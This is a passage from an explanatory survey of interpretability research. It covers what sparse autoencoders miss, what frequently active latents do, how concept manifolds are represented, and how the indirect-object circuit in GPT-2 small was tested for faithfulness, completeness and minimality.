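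They also found that larger SAEs struggle with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error by the same fixed number on every token predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well when the two differed greatly in size. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same on each token. So if an SAE explains a passage badly, a wider one with the same sparsity probably won't do much better.

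### Why predictable error need not mean missing features

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues suggest that an SAE's error has three sources: features for which it has no latent, a dense part of the activation, such as noise, that a few latents can't describe, and error that the SAE adds by getting a feature's direction or strength slightly wrong. They hypothesise that the linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and the nonlinear error mostly from the third.

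A regression can't confirm that an SAE is missing features, because the SAE's error can be perfectly predictable even when no feature is missing. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features, and an SAE has a latent for each but always underestimates the first by 20 percent. The error is 0.2 times the first feature, which a linear regression would predict exactly. Dense noise can be just as predictable. If it occupied fifty directions that the SAE ignored, a regression could predict the error from those fifty coordinates.

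Engels and colleagues checked whether their regression was only detecting reconstructions that were too short. The reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but if the SAEs had shrunk everything equally, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, which rules out equal shrinkage but not unequal shrinkage. In the example with two features, the error also has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the activation if the first feature has strength 1 and the second has strength 1.73.

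The opposite mistake is also possible, because missing features can end up in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and hid some of those directions from a simulated SAE. All of the error came from the hidden features, but the linear regression couldn't recover all of it, and it did worst when they hid an intermediate number of features.

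The method worked better when they used an SAE's own reconstructions as the activations. They removed some latents, added noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error, and used the regression to estimate each kind of noise. The estimates correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. The split is therefore informative if a model's missing features resemble the ones its SAE has already learned, but nobody knows whether they do.

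### What the two parts contain

Engels and colleagues then tested the linear and nonlinear errors separately. In one test, they used a linear regression to predict a vector's squared length, which works for sparse features but not for dense noise. For example, suppose an activation contains one or both of two perpendicular features, with strengths 2 and 3. Its squared length is 4, 9 or 13, and a regression that multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 3 predicts all three values exactly. The squared length of whole activations was almost perfectly predictable, and that of the linear error was more predictable than that of the nonlinear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

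They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher for interpretability. Both differences are small. Even the better SAE left more than half of the variance unexplained, so the linear error doesn't consist only of ordinary features that more latents would capture.

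Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains information, because adding it back also makes the activation more like the ones that later layers normally receive, which could improve performance by itself.

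*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, presents evidence that the error does contain information. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs. When they copied the error between prompts with singular and plural subjects, the model moved towards the verb form that fit the prompt the error came from. They didn't test whether the linear or the nonlinear part of the error was responsible.

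The average effect on ordinary text can also hide a large effect on a particular behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wes Gurnee and others split the vector for a concept into two parts. The smaller part consisted of up to 16 directions chosen for their influence on which words the model would produce, and typically held 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. When the researchers replaced this part with the matching part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. When they replaced the rest of the vector instead, this happened in 5 percent of trials. An SAE could therefore miss 6 percent of the variance and lose most of what determines an answer, although the experiment didn't test whether SAEs do this.

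### Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error comes from the SAE itself, a better SAE should reduce it. Engels and colleagues first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear error. The encoder's choice of latents is therefore not the main cause, which may instead be the limit on how many latents can be active at once, inaccurate directions in the dictionary, or the activations themselves.

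Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error at one layer from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Those reconstructions predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure is misleading because they defined the error partly by subtracting that reconstruction.

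### Checking SAEs against a chessboard

Researchers can find out more directly what an SAE has missed if they already know what the model represents. Adam Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 with models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. Such a model has to keep track of the pieces on the board to predict legal moves.

For each property of the board, researchers looked for a single latent that detects it. They also tried to rebuild the whole board from latents that were right at least 95 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues report the chess results on scales from 0 to 1.

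| Source of information | Detecting a property | Rebuilding the board |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs trained on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs had clearly learned something about chess, but simple classifiers extracted far more information from the same activations. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rules. If an SAE spreads a property over ten latents that are each right 80 percent of the time, the rebuilding rule ignores all ten, although together they might identify the property reliably. Looking for one clean latent per concept undercounts spread-out information in the same way.

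### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In March 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, then with random points just as far from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model depends on.

Gurnee's comparison may have been unfair because the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, including the many in which real activations hardly vary. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel therefore tried moving the activation towards a different, randomly chosen activation. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this also removes part of the original activation, which does extra damage and makes SAE errors look mild by comparison.

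Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two activations unrelated to the current one and rescaled it to the length of the SAE's error. They used both real activations and random ones with the same mean and covariance. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the resulting errors did about as much damage as the SAE's. In other layers the match was usually closer than with Gurnee's method, but it varied a good deal.

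SAE errors are therefore probably not unusually harmful for their size, but they aren't harmless. In layer 6, they did about as much damage as typical differences between activations. They should have done much less if the SAE had discarded only noise that doesn't affect the model's output.

The best comparison is still unclear. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 responds more to changes towards real activations than to random changes. Combining SAE latents in realistic proportions made artificial activations more like real ones. However, small changes to a real activation hardly affect the model's output, and the artificial activations lacked this stability.

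Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct a model's activations. Dan Braun and colleagues developed end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent this direction, while an end-to-end SAE used two. An ordinary SAE can therefore fill much of its dictionary with latents for a strong signal that the model barely uses.

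Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing activations along the latent directions of end-to-end SAEs affected the model no more than doing so with ordinary SAEs, though they had expected a larger effect. The effect was smaller than with ordinary SAEs for a version trained only on the model's predictions.

### Training SAEs on one kind of text

Another remedy is to train an SAE on a single subject, so that its latents aren't used up on other subjects. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones.

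The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose SAEs at every level of sparsity, and the model's performance fell less when O'Neill and colleagues replaced its activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions. The medical SAEs also had latents for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste. The general-purpose latents that O'Neill and colleagues show for comparison include several for common words, such as "often" and "get".

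Less of the medical SAEs' error was linearly predictable, which fits the idea that they had learned features the general SAEs lacked. But their nonlinear FVU was higher, so specialised training did not reduce the nonlinear part of the error. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, which can be true of the total even when the nonlinear part grows. For example, if an SAE's linear error falls from 0.15 to 0.02 while its nonlinear error rises from 0.15 to 0.18, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

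The comparison also gave the medical SAEs an advantage. Their training data consisted largely of exam questions in a uniform format, so they could learn that format as well as the medicine. Gemma Scope's SAEs had to represent many other kinds of text.

Training an SAE on specialised text can reveal features that are rare in general text but common in the setting a researcher cares about. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study by Connor Kissane and others in which SAEs trained on general text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. This helps only if researchers already know which kind of text to use. Someone who trains an SAE on medical text won't find a rare feature that responds to something else.

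### Features shaped like curves and surfaces

Some of what SAEs miss may be structure that a list of separate directions doesn't describe well. Models often arrange related concepts along a curve or surface, called a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday.

An SAE can represent a loop, such as a circle centred on zero, in two ways. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle exactly, as long as two can be active at once. Alternatively, the SAE can space many latents around the circle and activate only the nearest one. This leaves about 5 percent of the variance unexplained with 8 latents, and about 1.3 percent with 16. A sparsity penalty favours the second method because it uses fewer active latents, but each latent then covers only a small stretch of the circle.

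The error in this example approaches zero as the SAE gets wider, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, curved features alone don't explain why the total error seems to level off. Curved features are mainly a problem for researchers who interpret latents one at a time.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent concept manifolds in practice. They call it capture when a small, fixed group of latents reproduces the whole manifold, and shattering when separate latents each cover their own piece. Dilution falls between the two, with many overlapping latents jointly representing the manifold and no small group sufficient to reproduce it.

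Researchers first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with several shapes combined in each activation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) captured the shapes best with about four latents active. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them. With real activations, researchers don't know which shapes are present, so they can't easily find the best number of active latents.

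Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. To find curved features, they wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, a colour or a year. They added latents one by one to see how well a small group could rebuild each feature's shape. On average, the reconstructions kept improving long after the group had more latents than the shape had dimensions, so the SAEs were mostly diluting the shapes across many latents.

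Most of the SAEs had latents that responded to the last digit of a year, so they became active once every ten years. Other latents indicated the decade. A researcher looking at a last-digit latent might label it "years ending in 7", which would be accurate but would not show that the model places all the years along one continuous curve.

There is some evidence that models use these shapes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions changed gradually too. This is stronger evidence that the positions matter than that the curve between them does, because a network would probably respond gradually to any smooth path between two points.

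Researchers may also lose part of a shape if they keep only its directions of greatest variance. Olah warned in July 2024 that a curve can look clean when plotted along its first few principal components, and that what seems like noise in the remaining components may help the model tell nearby points apart.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover whole shapes by grouping latents after training. Grouping latents that point in similar directions failed, because two latents on opposite sides of a loop point in opposite directions even though they belong to the same feature. Grouping them by which ones tend to be active together and which almost never are, after accounting for the activity of all the others, worked better. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without anyone specifying those concepts in advance, as well as a new group for how uncertain or imprecise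 a scientific measurement is.

Bhalla and colleagues directly compared grouping methods on only three shapes, with three latents for each. They describe grouping as a workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the activity patterns that grouping relies on.

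## What frequently active latents do

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contain some dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic admitted that they had often assumed this activity was noise. Studying what dense latents do is therefore a direct way to test what researchers missed by dismissing them.

### How a sparsity penalty favours rare activity

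The preference for rarely active latents begins in the training loss. Suppose an SAE's loss includes a penalty of 1 for each active latent on each token, and an activation contains two signals.

| Signal | Values | Average error if the SAE omits it | Lowest average penalty for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 on half of all tokens, −0.5 on the rest | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 on one token in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

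The SAE can represent one of A's two values with its constant term, but it still needs a latent active on half of all tokens to represent the other. Training will therefore include B and omit A, although omitting A adds 25 times as much error as omitting B would. A may matter even more to the model's predictions than its variance suggests. In a TopK SAE, a dense latent instead takes up one of the $k$ places on a large share of tokens.

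A dense latent can survive if it reduces the reconstruction error enough each time it is active. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that a penalty on the number of active latents depends only on their average frequency. One latent active on 30 percent of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 300 latents each active on 0.1 percent. So the dense latents in SAEs probably represent unusually strong signals, while weaker dense signals end up in the reconstruction error.

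Training can also break up a dense latent by shifting what it represents to rarer latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for nouns and another for the word "table". Both are active on "table", and each adds a penalty. If the "table" latent's direction also includes the noun direction, the noun latent can stay inactive on that word, which removes one penalty without adding any error. Once this has happened for every common noun, the noun latent is active only on the remaining nouns. Researchers call this feature absorption. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which announces a set of SAEs designed to resist it, gives parts of speech as a typical example of features that get absorbed.

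In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised SAE that penalises the sum of its activations. If one latent is active only when another is, as a "labrador" latent would be with a "dog" latent, the solution can't be optimal unless the two point in exactly the same direction. So the absence of a general dog latent in an SAE isn't evidence that the model has no general representation of dogs.

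### Why researchers tried to remove dense latents

Researchers had reasonable grounds to be suspicious of dense latents. Gao and colleagues found many of them when they allowed 512 active latents per token in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions. An SAE allowed that many can act like principal component analysis, with latents that are active nearly all the time. These latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

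Smith and colleagues also worried that the usual interpretability scores hide dense latents. If an SAE had 15,900 latents that each detect a particular pair of words, and 100 dense latents that do the rest of the reconstruction, the average latent would be easy to explain, but most of the latents active on any given token would not be. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

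To discourage dense latents, they added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, and $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. If $f_0$ is 0.1, a latent that is active on half of all tokens has a penalty of $3\lambda$ instead of $0.5\lambda$. Five latents that are each active on a different tenth of the tokens have a total penalty of $\lambda$, so the penalty strongly favors splitting the dense latent into five.

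On a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this penalty removed most dense latents and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Frequency-weighted interpretability scores mostly improved. But Smith and colleagues weren't sure that removing dense latents was a good idea. The latents might represent something meaningful that nobody had interpreted, or the penalty might just split them into rarer, equally obscure latents. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their write-up that introduced the penalty, similarly objected that if the dense latents covered a part of the activation that really is dense, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while taking the SAE further from the model's own features.

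### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training creates dense latents by itself. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace its dense latents span, which is the set of all directions that combinations of those latents can produce. They then set that part of the activations to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

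With the dense subspace removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. This held for dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, as their number settled early and then stayed about the same.

The experiment shows that dense latents come from something in the activations, because if they were an accident of training, new ones should have appeared in the second SAE. It doesn't show that the model uses whatever they come from. The dense subspace probably contained much more of the variance than the subspace of the rarer latents, so the control would have been more convincing if it had removed an equal amount of variance.

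An earlier workshop paper on the same question, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. The dense latents spanned much the same subspace each time, although the individual latents differed. A label for one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary direction within a real subspace.

### Two latents for one line

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by how closely its encoder and decoder directions oppose those of its best match, with 1 for an exact opposite. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and TopK SAEs.

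The likely reason is that a latent's activation can't be negative. If a model stores a quantity as a position along a line, such as how far into a text the current token is, the SAE needs one latent for values above a midpoint and another for values below it.

Dorrell's analysis shows why two latents are enough. Take a quantity $x$ that varies along a single line, and an SAE with a constant term $b$. One latent represents the distance above $b$, and the other represents the distance below it. If the SAE reconstructs $x$ almost perfectly, the sum of its activations over all tokens is

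$$\sum_i |x_i - b|$$

This sum is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$. Each latent is then active on at most half of the tokens, which fits the finding that dense latents are rarely active on more than 50 percent of tokens. If more than half of the tokens share the lowest value of $x$, that value is the median, and one latent is enough because no token has a value below it.

The SAE therefore creates the pairs, even if the line comes from the model. Dorrell also cites evidence that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take negative values. The proof covers only SAEs that penalise the sum of activations, whereas Sun and colleagues studied SAEs that limit the number of active latents.

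A researcher who interprets the two latents separately could easily miss that they are halves of one variable. This may be partly why dense latents looked obscure.

### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues then used the public Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B to investigate what dense latents represent. They sorted some of the latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
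|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Correlation |
| Context-binding | The topic under discussion at that point in the text | Steering |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Output weights |
| Nullspace | In some cases, the model's confidence | Ablation |
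| Principal-component | Unknown | Alignment with the direction of greatest variance |

To find position latents, the researchers projected activations onto each latent's direction and correlated the results with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. The paragraph latents they examined were unaffected by extra line breaks inserted into the text, so they seem to track real paragraphs and not just formatting. It makes sense for such a signal to be dense, since a model always needs its position in a sentence to predict when the sentence will end.

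Meaningful-word latents appear mainly in the early layers. Whether a token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicted their activity with a score of about 0.8, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The fit is loose, and there is no test of whether the model uses these latents.

Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer, where they raise or lower the logits of many tokens with the same first letter. One is active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Other latents in the same SAE do the same for tokens that share a longer beginning, such as "br", and are active on less than 1 percent of tokens. Someone who studied only the rare latents would find those for longer beginnings but miss those for single letters.

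The principal-component class is the least informative. One pair of dense latents lies close to the direction of greatest variance, but nobody knows what it does. The other dense latents mostly lie outside the top five principal components, so they don't simply help the SAE reconstruct the directions with the most variance.

### Latents whose topic changes with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text. In one document, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and the latent pointing in the opposite direction was active on a search for a buyer. In another document, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that these context-binding latents work like a computer register, which holds different values at different times, and that the model uses one direction to track whatever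 the current topic is.

They tested this by steering. They gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages on which each latent in a pair was active. They let the model continue the text three times, once normally, once with a push along the first latent's direction, and once with a push along the second's. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's passages or the second's, or whether it was unclear.

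For several pairs, more than three quarters of the changes in judgement went in the direction of the push, compared with about half expected by chance. The judge's answers also depended heavily on the source of the example passages. For the 11 pairs that changed the judgement most often, the judge answered "unclear" in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

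This difference arises partly because a continuation has more in common with earlier passages of the same text than with passages about something else. The judge would therefore find the comparison easier even if the latents had a fixed meaning. The changes in judgement are better evidence, because both sets of passages came from the same text. Even so, Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent represents one abstract property that coincides with different topics in different texts.

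The usual method of labelling latents works badly for frequently active ones. When a language model explained one of these latents from five passages in a single text, it produced specific labels such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series". Given passages from five different texts, it produced vague ones, such as lists of related items. Researchers usually draw their top examples from many texts, so they would see only the vague labels and probably set the latent aside as uninterpretable.

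### Changing confidence through normalisation

Nullspace latents are hard to explain for a different reason. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits, maps a few directions almost to zero, and these directions form its approximate null space. A component that writes only to them hardly changes any logit directly, so it looks useless to a researcher who ranks components by the tokens they promote.

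However, the model normalises the stream before this conversion. Suppose the stream contains only a part that the unembedding matrix can read, and this part has length 3. Normalisation scales it to length 1, and the top two logits end up 5 apart. If a component then adds a vector of length 4 in the null space, the total length becomes $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so normalisation shrinks the readable part to length 0.6 and the gap between the logits to 3. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of the top one would fall from 99.3 to 95.3 percent. The added vector makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens.

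Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had already found neurons that work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed some neurons in GPT-2's final layer with large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. The large weights suggested that these neurons mattered, because training constantly shrinks weights and would have removed large ones that did nothing. Researchers call them entropy neurons, since entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are.

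Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, once normally and once with the normalisation frozen, so the model kept dividing by the same number as before the ablation. Freezing didn't significantly change the effect of ablating the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of ablating the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

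Entropy neurons in GPT-2 appear to act as a hedge. When a text repeats itself, the model can assign a very high probability to the repetition continuing. The entropy neurons lower that probability, which limits the loss if the repetition stops. Direct logit attribution, a common method that multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely, would miss this role.

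Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism among dense latents. In the final layer, only 0.4 percent of all latents were noticeably aligned with the null space, but three quarters of those were dense. Removing the information along some of these latents' directions changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than doing the same for randomly chosen latents. For the pair with the largest effect, freezing the normalisation greatly reduced the change. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is still unknown.

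This is the strongest evidence in the taxonomy that dense latents do something useful, because it includes both an intervention and a test of the mechanism. Several selection rules can all miss these latents, because the latents are active too often to look meaningful, their top examples have no clear theme, and they mostly promote obscure tokens that the model rarely saw in training.

### How much remains unexplained

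Overall, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. In the final layer, nullspace latents make up 40 percent of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20 percent, so these two classes together cover up to 60 percent. Some classified latents, such as the principal-component pair, remain unexplained.

Sun and colleagues don't claim that all the other frequently active latents are meaningful. Some may be noisy mixtures of many sparse features. Others may span a real dense subspace without lining up with the variables the model uses, since an SAE can reconstruct a subspace equally well from many sets of directions. Their detailed interpretation comes from one small model, with one SAE per layer.

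Anthropic's researchers studied a different kind of dictionary, a transcoder with 30 million latents that covers all layers of one of the company's Claude models. They found plausible interpretations for six of its ten densest latents, including commas, line breaks and places where a sentence could end, but they didn't test these labels with interventions. They had expected such a large dictionary to split dense latents into rarer ones, so they took the presence of these ten as a sign that all of them have some role. They found no opposite pairs, which fits the view that pairing depends on the tool.

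After the paper by Sun and colleagues came out, Google DeepMind nevertheless went further in removing dense latents in its second public collection of SAEs and transcoders, for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a strong frequency penalty can eliminate every latent that is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the dictionaries in the collection had a penalty of this kind. McDougall and colleagues found that more frequent latents were only slightly less interpretable than rarer ones.

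Researchers using this collection are therefore unlikely to find a single latent for a token's position in its sentence, even if Gemma 3 has a direction for it. The information may be split among rarer latents or missing from the reconstruction. The penalty leaves the model unchanged but makes its dense computation harder to find with one of the field's main public tools.

Whether a latent exceeds the 10 percent threshold also depends on the text. A latent for Finnish would be rare in a mostly English collection and dense in a Finnish one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens in at least one language, so it keeps the frequently active latents that other researchers filter out.

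### Very large activations and attention sinks

Conversely, some signals attract more study than their content warrants because they are large. The best-known examples occur at attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the text. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to collect must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token and collect very little information from it. A few coordinates of the residual stream at these tokens often have values hundreds of times larger than normal.

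These values would come first in almost any ranking by strength. They can also account for most of the variance in a layer, so an SAE may use many latents to represent them, like the one that used hundreds for a single direction. A researcher who picked latents at random from such an SAE could spend a long time studying mostly routine internal functions.

Ablation might not correct the ranking. If a researcher removed the signal that marks a sink, the heads that rely on it would spread their attention over other tokens and add irrelevant information to the residual stream. The loss could rise sharply even though the signal contained no information about the text. A large ablation effect shows that the model depends on a component, but not that the component helps explain any particular answer.

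Researchers can limit the problem by leaving out the tokens where it occurs. McDougall and colleagues exclude special tokens, including the one that marks the start of a text, when they calculate reconstruction scores. This keeps any extreme values there from dominating the averages, but the scores then don't measure how well the SAEs reconstruct those tokens.

Attention sinks may also account for some of the unexplained dense latents. Sun and colleagues suggest that the nullspace latents with no effect on entropy could track the sink signal, because earlier work linked that signal to the same null space. They didn't test this. If they are right, some of the latents that researchers dismissed for being active too often are part of the same mechanism as the largest activations.

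## Tests of whether a circuit is complete

A circuit is supposed to contain the components that carry out a behaviour, so a researcher who publishes one is also making a claim about the rest of the model, unlike a researcher who explains a single latent. Researchers can look for omissions by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. The standard tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which presents a circuit for choosing the indirect object in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

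### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly changed the logits of the two names, then for heads that influenced those heads.

1. At the second "John", seven heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Two previous-token heads help some of them do this.
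2. At the last token, four "S-inhibition" heads pick up this record and steer other heads away from "John", the subject.
3. Three name-mover heads therefore attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which matter mostly when the ordinary name movers stop working.

GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the means from sentences with three different names, because means from the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name had been repeated.

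### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. $F(C)$ is the value when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and $F(M \setminus K)$ is the value when they ablate only a set of components $K$.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model, so this difference should be small:

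$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

Completeness requires the two to stay similar when researchers remove the same components from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this difference should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to make a difference in some situation. For each $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which this difference is large:

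$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. Removing both heads reduces the difference to 0.

| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but it fails the completeness test because removing A leaves the circuit empty while the full model still uses B. The circuit with both heads passes the completeness test. It also passes the minimality test because removing A makes a difference of 3 once B is gone, even though removing either head alone changes nothing.

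If the model has a third head, D, that is also sufficient, a circuit with only A and B matches the model when researchers remove either head and falls short only when they remove both. With more redundancy, they have to remove larger groups to expose the missing head, which is why completeness covers every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many sentences. The number is far larger when researchers define a circuit by its connections. One version of the indirect-object circuit has 963 connections, and so about $10^{290}$ subsets.

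### Where the circuit failed

Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46, or 13 percent, of the model's. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Two of the backup heads passed even though they changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

They tested completeness on a sample of subsets rather than all of them. They removed ten random sets of heads, then whole classes such as all the name movers, and the circuit and the model stayed close in each case. Finally, they searched for the worst case by adding heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the discrepancy. This produced sets that left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Most of the sets had no obvious theme, so they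 gave little indication of what the circuit was missing.

The search was designed to find failures, so 3.09 is not a typical error. Removing several heads at once can also put a model into unusual states. But completeness is a claim about every subset, and the problem had not shown up in the random samples.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be missing components. Wang and colleagues built a naive version of their circuit with about half the heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers, among others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. The omissions may partly cancel out, since backup heads mostly raise the logit difference and negative heads lower it. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them quickly showed that the naive circuit was incomplete.

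These tests also covered only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place, so the "circuit alone" still included all of them. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. A search that tests one MLP at a time would therefore leave out nearly all of them, even though they are essential as a group.

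Wang and colleagues also tried passages in which both names appear twice, because a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes before the one about John's gift. If the three-step account is right, the model should do worse on these passages, and the average logit difference did fall from 3.55 to 1.23. Adding an extra mention of John instead did not lower it. With Mary repeated, the model still preferred the right name 77 percent of the time, although a rule that drops every repeated name would eliminate both. This fits Stephen Casper's observation that GPT-2 small has other ways to identify indirect objects.

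### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had begun to copy the right name. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one now increased it. Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups because they were outside the other groups and had an effect above 2 percent, a threshold they admit was arbitrary.

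They suspected this happened because GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which rewards redundancy. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer's attention or MLP at a time.

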